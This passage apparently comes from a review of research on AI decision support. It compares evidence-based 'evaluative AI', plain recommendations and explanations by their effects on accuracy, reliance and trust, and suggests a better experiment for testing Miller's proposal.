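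In the experiments, people who saw this evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, or an explanation without a recommendation. However, they were slightly more likely than the recommendation group to ignore the AI when it was right. This may be acceptable if following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions. People who received evidence from the AI took longer to decide, and many engaged with the evidence only superficially. Withholding the AI's verdict doesn't ensure that people weigh the evidence, since they can just choose whichever side has more of it.

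He et al. based one of their scripted conversations on Miller's idea and found no significant difference in trust or reliance between it and the ordinary one. This is weak evidence against Miller's proposal, because people in that group still saw the AI's verdict before the conversation. The chatbot then discussed their reasons, but mainly by showing how the model treated the same features. Researchers could test the proposal by letting two groups question the same evidence for and against each decision and showing the AI's verdict to only one of them.
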